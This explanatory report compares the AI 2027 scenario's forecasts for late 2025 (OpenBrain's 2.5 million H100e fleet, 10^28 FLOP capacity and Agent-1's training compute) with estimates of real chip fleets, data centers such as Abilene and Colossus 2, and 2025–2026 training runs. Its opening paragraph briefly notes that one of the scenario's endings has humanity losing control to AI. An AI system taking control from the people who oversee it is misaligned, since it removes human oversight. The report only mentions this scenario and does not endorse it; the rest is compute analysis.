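# AI 2027's forecast for late 2025: OpenBrain's data centers and the Agent-1 model

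## What did AI 2027 forecast for late 2025, and how were the numbers derived?

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to AI that surpasses humans at every task by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity loses control, and in the other, people slow down. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Lifland a competitive forecaster. Larsen had done AI safety research, and Dean was a Harvard student who wrote the hardware forecast. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

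The title, which has misled some readers, gives the year the authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all human intellectual work. They did not think AGI more likely than not by then. When a forecaster sees a long tail of later possibilities, the median (the date with even odds on either side) falls after the most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the authors' own organization, AI Futures Project, gives medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland when AI 2027 was published. In a reply to Randaly's *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), a critique on the forum LessWrong, Dean called the scenario "not a median forecast but a modal forecast". Lifland added that the story kept its date partly because Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began,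 and redating the story after that median moved later "would have been a bunch of work".

This matters less for late 2025 than for later years. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it largely extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The hardware numbers also came early, and Lifland recalled in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had "basically just ported" them into the scenario. They are also unusually easy to check. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions graded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concerned computing power.

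### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on a computer. The usual measure of the size of a model's training is the total number of FLOP used, and the capacity to perform them is called "compute". Companies often don't publish the total, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI trends, multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. Its worked example is an image model that took 2,500 days of work on a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

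Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert whole fleets into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement behind the scenario's hardware numbers, puts an H100 at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's later B200 performs 2.5 × 10^15, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) instead compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic where possible, so two counts of the same fleet may not agree exactly.

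A chip's utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves on real work. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs, and Dean uses 30% in some places and 40% in others. Newer figures suggest that these values may be too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a measured utilization of 21% in steady running, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. To estimate the cost of recent models, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35%. Every FLOP estimate below is proportional to utilization.

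Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, so that after "Pleased to meet" it produces "you". In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, behave in certain ways and complete tasks, largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training. Dean's totals for OpenBrain's models cover both stages, and for 2025 he splits the compute evenly between them.

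### OpenBrain's data centers

The main text of the scenario has only one sentence on the data centers, which says that OpenBrain is building the biggest the world has ever seen. The quantities are in a footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a network of campuses across the United States, with 2.5 million H100e in total, $100 billion spent so far and 2 gigawatts (GW) of power draw online. Construction is under way to at least double this through 2026. Fiber-optic cable worth billions of dollars connects the campuses, so that they can work almost as if they were next to each other. Other companies are also spending heavily on giant data centers, and AI 2027 puts them 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain.

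OpenBrain trains its next model, Agent-1, on this hardware mainly to speed up AI research and so outpace its Chinese and American rivals.

The footnote's power figure is closer to the supplement's projections for 2025 than its dollar figure is. Dividing 2 GW by 2.5 million H100e gives 800 watts each, compared with the 750 watts that Dean projects for 2025. Dividing $100 billion the same way gives $40,000 each, which is his figure for 2024. At his 2025 figure of $25,000, the same fleet would cost a little over $60 billion. Neither of the footnote's figures is wrong, because a real fleet mixes old and new chips.

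In the story, OpenBrain is already building data centers in late 2025, but in the supplement the leading AI company mostly rents them and decides to build its own only toward the end of 2026. Dean puts that company's compute bill for 2025 at $12.5 billion in one table and $16 billion in another, both far below $100 billion. The $100 billion makes most sense as the cost of the machines OpenBrain uses, whoever paid for them. The scenario's website likewise separates the two figures for 2026, listing $200 billion as the cost of owning OpenBrain's active compute and $40 billion as its compute costs that year.

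OpenBrain does not stand for any one real firm. In the LessWrong thread, Dean explained that its revenue forecast was roughly the maximum across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. If the hardware forecast works the same way, the fair comparison is with whichever company had the most hardware.

### The sum behind 10^28

Once the new data centers are running, the authors write, OpenBrain will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP. A footnote adds that this would take 150 days. They do not show the multiplication, but it is easy to rebuild from the fleet in the other footnote, with utilization at 40%:

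2.5 million chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% × 150 days ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

Over 150 days, or about 13 million seconds, 30% utilization gives 9.7 × 10^27, almost exactly the published figure. The Beam report's 21% utilization would give 6.8 × 10^27. The claim's arithmetic is therefore sound, given the utilization rates people assumed in early 2025.

The calculation also assumes that every chip on every campus works on the same training run for five months. No company with customers operates that way. OpenBrain would have to stop serving its users, halt its other experiments, and make campuses across the country train one model together. AI 2027 addresses the last problem with its fiber links, but in the supplement, Dean expected the largest runs to span only perhaps two or three data centers. He also gave training only 40% of the leading company's compute. With 40% of the fleet, and utilization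 still at 40%, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 290 days.

The 10^28 FLOP figure is a capacity, not the amount used to train Agent-1. The supplement and a graphic on the website put Agent-1's training compute at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, two-fifths as much. The two figures are easy to confuse because AI 2027 mentions 10^28 FLOP just before it introduces Agent-1 and doesn't give Agent-1's total in the main text.

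That confusion carries over to the comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. AI 2027 calls 10^28 FLOP "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but it gives GPT-4's compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the ratio 500. For Agent-1, the ratio is 200. A factor of 1,000 appears in the supplement, where Dean divides 2 × 10^28 by 2 × 10^25, but that calculation is for Agent-2, whose training runs into 2027. The error is only a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI bases its own estimate on secondhand reporting and labels it "speculative", meaning that it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

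### From the world's chips to Agent-1

The 10^28 figure comes from imagining one fleet running at full capacity. Dean reaches 4 × 10^27 by starting with all the AI chips in the world and narrowing them down to those used for one company's training runs.

He first estimates how fast the world's stock of AI compute will grow, and splits that growth into better chips and more chips. For better chips, he uses Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x a year and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's top chip was due to become six times faster in three years but also 2.4 times larger, which leaves a gain of 2.5x for a given area of silicon, or 1.35x a year compounded.

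Dean identifies two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were not a bottleneck, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. Suppliers of packaging and memory were planning for growth of about 1.6x a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double output annually, then divided that by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make, which left growth of 1.65x a year.

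Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth in the world's compute of about 2.25x a year. Dean forecasts that it will rise from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean estimated the leading company's share from reports of OpenAI's costs, which implied that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024. He guessed that the number had reached 460,000 by December, a little over 5% of the world total. He then assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would stay in front and that its share would grow about 1.5x a year, reaching 20% by the end of 2027. Combined with growth in the world total, this means the leader's compute would grow 3.4x a year.

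The last step is to estimate the share of that compute used for training runs, which Dean sets at 40% for 2025. Serving customers takes another 30% and generating synthetic training data 20%, with the remainder going to experiments, internal use of AI and monitoring. He carried the 40% over from his estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and the support for it is weak. He calls it consistent with one pre-training run on 100,000 chips for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips for two and a half months. But those two jobs use 650,000 chip-months, which is only about 22% of the 3 million that 250,000 chips supply in a year.

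These are the resulting rows for OpenBrain's first three models, with the multiple of GPT-4 added:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Leader's share | Share used for training | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10^27 | 50 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 | 200 |
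| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 | 1,000 |

The Agent-1 row is simple to reproduce. Nine percent of 18 million is 1.62 million H100e, and 40% of that is about 650,000. Run those for eight months, or 21 million seconds, at 30% utilization:

650,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30% × 21 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

Dean's annual budget gives the same result. He has the company using an average of 1 million H100e over 2025, which yields about 10^28 FLOP for all purposes, and 40% of that is again 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The story therefore describes a possible training run of 10^28 FLOP, which is as much as the leading company's total compute for the year in the supplement.

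The story and the supplement give different sizes for OpenBrain's fleet. The supplement's Agent-1 row lists 1.62 million H100e, about a third less than the 2.5 million in the story's footnote. To own 2.5 million out of 18 million, OpenBrain would need a 14% share, which Dean does not give it until Agent-2. Timing may explain some of the gap, since his figures are averages over a period and the fleet is growing fast, and 2.5 million is midway between his averages for 2025 and 2026. Still, the forecast is harder to meet if it is checked against the story's figure.

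The dates also conflict. In the story, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, but Dean's run continues until February 2026. If it stopped at the end of December, it would have used only about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. AI 2027 calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer because companies keep updating their models afterwards, but this only partly resolves the conflict.

Dean labelled the sections on chip production and on who uses the chips "uncertain but informed". He labelled the section on how a company divides up its own compute "exploratory", meaning a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The table of training runs is in a later section that also carries the "informed" label, but every row depends on the share of compute used for training, which comes from the exploratory section. If training took 20% of the leader's compute instead of 40%, Agent-1's training compute would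 fall to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, even with the same number of chips in the world.

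## Were data centers of that size built?

Companies rarely disclose how they divide up their chips, but outsiders can estimate how many they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five leading developers at the end of 2025. The figures cover all the hardware each developer used, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of OpenBrain's 2.5 million |
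|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 70% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 48% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 40% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 25% |

OpenAI came closest to OpenBrain, but even the top of its range is below 2.5 million. Google DeepMind's range barely reaches that number, mostly because it is so wide. Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, and outsiders have to guess how many go to its AI lab rather than to cloud customers, search and advertising.

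The power forecast was almost exact. AI 2027 predicted 2 GW for OpenBrain, and OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier.

OpenAI's fleet matched OpenBrain's power use with 30% fewer H100e because it used about 1,090 watts per H100e, against OpenBrain's 800. Most of the difference comes from older chips, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An H100, with its share of the server and networking equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, or roughly 830 watts per H100e. OpenAI rents chips on multi-year contracts, so its older ones stay in service, and Epoch AI assumes about three of them for every two new ones. OpenBrain's 800 watts would be about right for a company that had only new chips.

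OpenAI's chip count is estimated from its 1.9 GW of power. Epoch AI puts 90% odds on that figure being IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. If it also includes cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e. A separate calculation from spending supports the higher estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at going rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

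That bill is almost the same as the $16 billion in one of Dean's two tables. His forecast of the fleet for the Agent-1 training run, 1.62 million H100e, is also close to OpenAI's actual fleet. The supplement's forecast of the leading company's hardware was therefore about right, and OpenAI falls short only of the larger fleet in the scenario's footnote.

### Stargate and Colossus

Checking the forecast against press releases would have given a very different answer. In September 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reported a $400 billion expansion of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI runs with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Stargate's first building, in Abilene, Texas, was only just coming into full operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the site through satellite images, permits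 and company statements, dates the second building to about 24 December. Together, the two buildings had 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power, about a ninth of what OpenAI was using, and OpenAI rented the rest elsewhere.

By April 2026, Stargate had seven American sites, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029. Work had begun at all seven, but only Abilene was running any chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That survey counted four working buildings at Abilene, but days later a post by Oracle implied that there were still only two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which halved the site's estimated capacity. OpenAI also gave up an expansion that would have taken Abilene to 2.1 GW of total facility power, and Microsoft took over the neighboring site.

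xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built faster. It put up its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days in 2024. By the end of 2025 the site had about 230,000 chips, equal to some 276,000 H100s, and drew around 300 MW. Crews began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and its first 110,000 chips were running by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI and calls it SpaceXAI.

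| Site and date | IT power | Chips (H100e) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, end of 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| Abilene, late May 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Colossus 2, end of 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| Colossus 2, from June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |

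The November figure for Abilene is partly a guess. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI inferred the last two from the pace of construction.

A rough estimate from these costs puts OpenAI's whole fleet well below the $100 billion that OpenBrain had spent in the scenario. Each H100e at the two sites cost between $31,000 and $33,000. At that price the fleet would have cost about $55 billion, or $70 billion if every H100e had cost the $40,000 that Dean gives for 2024.

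SpaceX rents out part of this capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October, and a startup, Reflection AI, rented a smaller share. So the company that owns a giant data center may not be the one that trains models on it. SpaceX's two sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but its own AI lab could use only about 1.1 million of them, and the Google deal reduces that further.

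Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest site in late 2026. Its capacity is listed as 1,037 MW, ahead of both Abilene and Colossus 2. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

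### One campus or many

The scenario's forecast of a network of campuses holds up well. The largest site at the end of 2025 was New Carlisle, with about 470,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, less than a fifth of OpenBrain's fleet. Abilene held about 15% of OpenAI's chips. The largest site OpenAI used was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, which had 370,000 H100e that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

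A company limited to one site could do much less than the scenario implies. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP for each run, five months of work comes to:

23 runs × 2 × 10^25 FLOP × 5 months ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the 10^28 FLOP that OpenBrain's new data centers could deliver in about the same time. Over the eight months that Dean allows for Agent-1's training, Fairwater Atlanta could supply about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly the full 4 × 10^27 that Agent-1 needed, if it were used for nothing else. But the campus became the largest on record only in October 2025, so an eight-month run started then would have finished in mid-2026.

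OpenAI's entire fleet, treated as the scenario treats OpenBrain's, would have been enough for a run of almost 10^28 FLOP:

1.74 million chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% × 150 days ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP

So the 10^28 figure was reasonable as a measure of the leading company's total capacity. Using all of it on one model would still have meant training across distant sites, and Google had the strongest reputation for that. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in full operation, but left Google out of the comparison as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". OpenAI was in a weaker position because, as Dean had pointed out, it got its chips from at least three suppliers, and he doubted that the links between their data centers could support a run on many more than 100,000 chips. Google's experience makes training across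 linked campuses realistic, but it does not show that a company could train one model on all its data centers across the country.

Single sites are catching up with OpenBrain's network. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, enough to perform close to 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. In the scenario, OpenBrain's network could do this a little over a year earlier.

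### The world's chips and the money for them

Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Chips take time to install, so fewer were running, about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. Dean's forecast falls between the number sold and the number in use, but the growth rate was less accurate. Epoch AI finds that the stock roughly tripled during 2025, while Dean expected it to grow a little more than twofold from a higher starting point.

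Dean also forecast $400 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2025. The available figures are close to that, though no published total measures quite the same thing. AI Prophecy Index, a site that uses AI to help score public predictions, puts the capital spending of the big cloud companies at about $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. IEEE ComSoc, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports a projected $674 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate that such spending grows about 70% a year, that implies just under $400 billion for 2025. These sums include some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI and omit smaller builders, so they support the forecast only roughly.

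For 2026 Dean expected $600 billion, and the four companies' projected spending alone exceeds that.

This outcome would have surprised some early readers of AI 2027, who doubted that anyone could raise the money. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people in February 2025, and these readers asked why investors would now put up $100 billion for something larger. The doubts grew along with the announcements. In the autumn of 2025 the investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman bristled, replied that revenue was "well more" than that, and suggested it could reach $100 billion in 2027. The AI-skeptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At also objected to the physical plans. It estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost at least $32.5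 billion, which it then rounded up to $50 billion, and would take two and a half years to build.

The newsletter was about right on cost, as Abilene's comes to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. It was also about right on Abilene's timing, since the site took 29 months from land clearing to estimated completion, though Colossus 2 reached a greater capacity in 16 months.

The data centers were funded largely because OpenAI did not have to raise all the money itself. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and OpenAI pays to use them. The largest cloud companies put most of their operating profits into construction, and outside investors took on part of the risk. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of Hyperion, a Meta campus still under construction, and Meta leases the site, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Meta can leave if demand collapses, but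 it may then owe money if the property has lost too much value. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia offered more than $100 billion in guarantees for an 8 GW project in Ohio.

Customers' spending also grew. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The objection was therefore wrong about the hardware that the scenario placed in 2025. It still applies to the $1.4 trillion, most of which OpenAI has yet to pay, and arrangements like Hyperion's show that some builders want to be able to withdraw.

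### The authors' grade, and growth in 2026

In their February 2026 review, Lifland and Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their averages suggest that compute did better than most of the other subjects they reviewed. Overall progress was 75% of the scenario's speed when they averaged the predictions individually, which gives compute the most weight, and between 58% and 66% when they weighted each category equally. Epoch AI's company estimates, published seven months later, broadly support the verdict on compute.

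In the scenario, OpenBrain also at least doubles its capacity during 2026, and the scenario's website shows the company reaching 6 GW. OpenAI has almost certainly doubled its capacity in 2026. Between the end of 2025 and November 2026, Abilene alone added about 764,000 H100e, or 44% of OpenAI's total at the start of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

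The 6 GW figure is less certain. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch expected that much power to provide about four times the computing capacity of a year earlier. For OpenAI that would be around 7 million H100e, well above the 5 million that OpenBrain would have after doubling its fleet.

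## Was any model trained with as much compute as Agent-1?

On Dean's schedule, OpenBrain finishes Agent-0 in May 2025 with 10^27 FLOP and Agent-1 in February 2026 with 4 × 10^27. No real model is known to have used even Agent-0's compute by February 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026.

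These are Epoch AI's estimates for the big models of 2025:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Agent-0's | Share of Agent-1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | 6% | 2% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% | 4% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50% | 13% |
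| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | n/a | n/a |

Agent-1's training compute was somewhat above the existing trend. The compute used to train the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing at that pace from Grok 3 gives 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, a little over half of Agent-1's total. The known training runs fell well short of both the trend and Agent-1.

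### Estimating a run from outside

The estimate for Grok 3 is one of the better ones because xAI and Elon Musk disclosed details of the chips and the training time. For many other models, Epoch AI has only test scores to go on. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computing they do to work through a problem before answering raises their scores.

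The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is even rougher. Epoch AI based its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 on the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models, and labels the estimate "speculative".

The estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is probably too low, because it was inferred from benchmark scores and the model disappointed on benchmarks. At 40% utilization, that much compute would take about 18,500 H100s running for 100 days, a job unlikely to need more than one cluster. Yet OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whose remarks appear in the notes page *GPT 4.5*, recalled that no single cluster had enough compute and "we had to go to multicluster training". Dean's supplement allows for a pre-training run on 100,000 chips for four months in 2024, which at 30% to 40% utilization comes to between 3 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a more believable figure for GPT-4.5, and it is close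 to Grok 3's.

The higher figure also fits AI Futures Project's grade of its own forecast. In February 2026, its best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok 4 used about eight times as much and the guess was wrong, unless Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't count xAI as a leading company. If GPT-4.5 used 3 or 4 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 used only slightly more.

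They attached "extremely wide uncertainty" to the guess because companies' secrecy about training makes a larger run hard to rule out. Estimation errors of the usual size matter less for the comparison with Agent-1, since Grok 4's training compute would have to be eight times the estimate to reach 4 × 10^27. An undisclosed larger run is the more serious possibility.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

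OpenAI had enough computing capacity in 2025 for a far larger run than any it is known to have made. Suppose its fleet grew at a steady rate from 386,000 H100e at the start of the year to 1.74 million at the end. It would then have averaged about 0.9 million:

0.9 million chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30% × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is a rough estimate, and at 15% utilization it would be half as large. But it is close to the 10^28 FLOP that Dean estimated for the leading company that year. He expected two-fifths of that to go into training runs. If GPT-5 used less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, its final training run used less than 5% of the compute OpenAI had.

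Much of the rest probably went to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, ahead of final training runs and serving users. Dean had forecast that experiments, internal use and monitoring combined would take only 10% of compute in 2025. He expected research to become the main use of compute, with experiments alone reaching 35%, but not until 2027. So this "exploratory" part of his forecast, which Agent-1's size depended on, was wrong from the start.

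OpenAI also needed chips to serve users, which took 44% of its compute according to an estimate cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Such a run would tie up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible".

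### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

The shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train a model with as much compute as Agent-0 in early 2025, but not why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT had used far more than its predecessor. The best explanation is in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which attributes the decision to better returns from post-training.

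Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as helpful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

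Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself would have been slow and expensive, because reinforcement learning involves running the model through practice tasks and GPT-4.5 is large. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good training tasks to get it right. It had little time, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. In Epoch AI's view, OpenAI instead took a smaller model, scaled up its post-training as far as it could, and released the result in August.

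Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Dean had partly predicted this. He expected post-training to grow to the scale of pre-training in 2025, with both stages enormous. Instead, companies for a time used post-training as a substitute for pre-training.

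Large models were also expensive to serve. OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million that the model produced, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and the standard server of the time, with eight H100s, held 640 gigabytes. Larger models had to be spread across several servers, and the links between servers were slower than the links within one. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with fast links, which avoids much of this slowdown, but OpenAI was still installing them in 2025. Epoch AI is unsure how much the cost of serving influenced GPT-5's size, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one that was cheaper to serve.

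By one estimate, companies were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up with it in eight months, and scaling it further then substantially increases total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### Would anything 100 times larger come before 2027?

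Some early readers who doubted that investors would pay for OpenBrain's hardware also predicted that no training run 100 times larger would happen before 2027. They expected companies to turn to fine-tuning and products instead.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, no known run contradicts them. A hundred times GPT-4 is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's total, and a hundred times GPT-4.5 would be 3 × 10^28 or more. They were mostly wrong about the money, but the number of chips such a run needs was a better argument. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does roughly three times the work, so a run 100 times larger would need about 800,000 H100s for the same period. Agent-1, at 200 times GPT-4, would need about 1.7 million, nearly all of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Dean lowered the requirement to 650,000 by assuming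 an eight-month run.

You's own forecast was that even a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would not come until 2027. That one may have been too cautious.

### The largest models of 2026

Companies have said almost nothing about the compute behind their 2026 models. The model most likely to have set a new record for training compute early in the year was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organizations in April. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos's capabilities, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus line, but its author found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

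If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview at New Carlisle, the 470,000 H100e there at the end of 2025 could have supplied roughly 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 30% utilization. A third of the site would have supplied roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other sum starts from the model's size. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AI 2027*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov described "the big model of 2026" as having 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which it uses 1.3 trillion for each token. Nesov thought this might be roughly Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If the model learned from 120 tokens for each active parameter, a plausible ratio for this design, the total is:

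6 × 1.3 trillion parameters × 156 trillion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Both calculations rest on guesses, and neither estimates the compute of a disclosed training run. If they are about right, the largest models of spring 2026 reached Agent-0's compute roughly a year after OpenBrain did, and their compute was still only a third to a quarter of Agent-1's.

By mid-2026, hardware was no longer much of an obstacle. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e by June, enough for 4 × 10^27 FLOP in about 140 days at 30% utilization. But SpaceX rents part of the site to other companies, and there is no public estimate of a training run that size.

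### What OpenAI's loss record adds

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt this measure as a common basis for safety standards, and accepted that publishing the record would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

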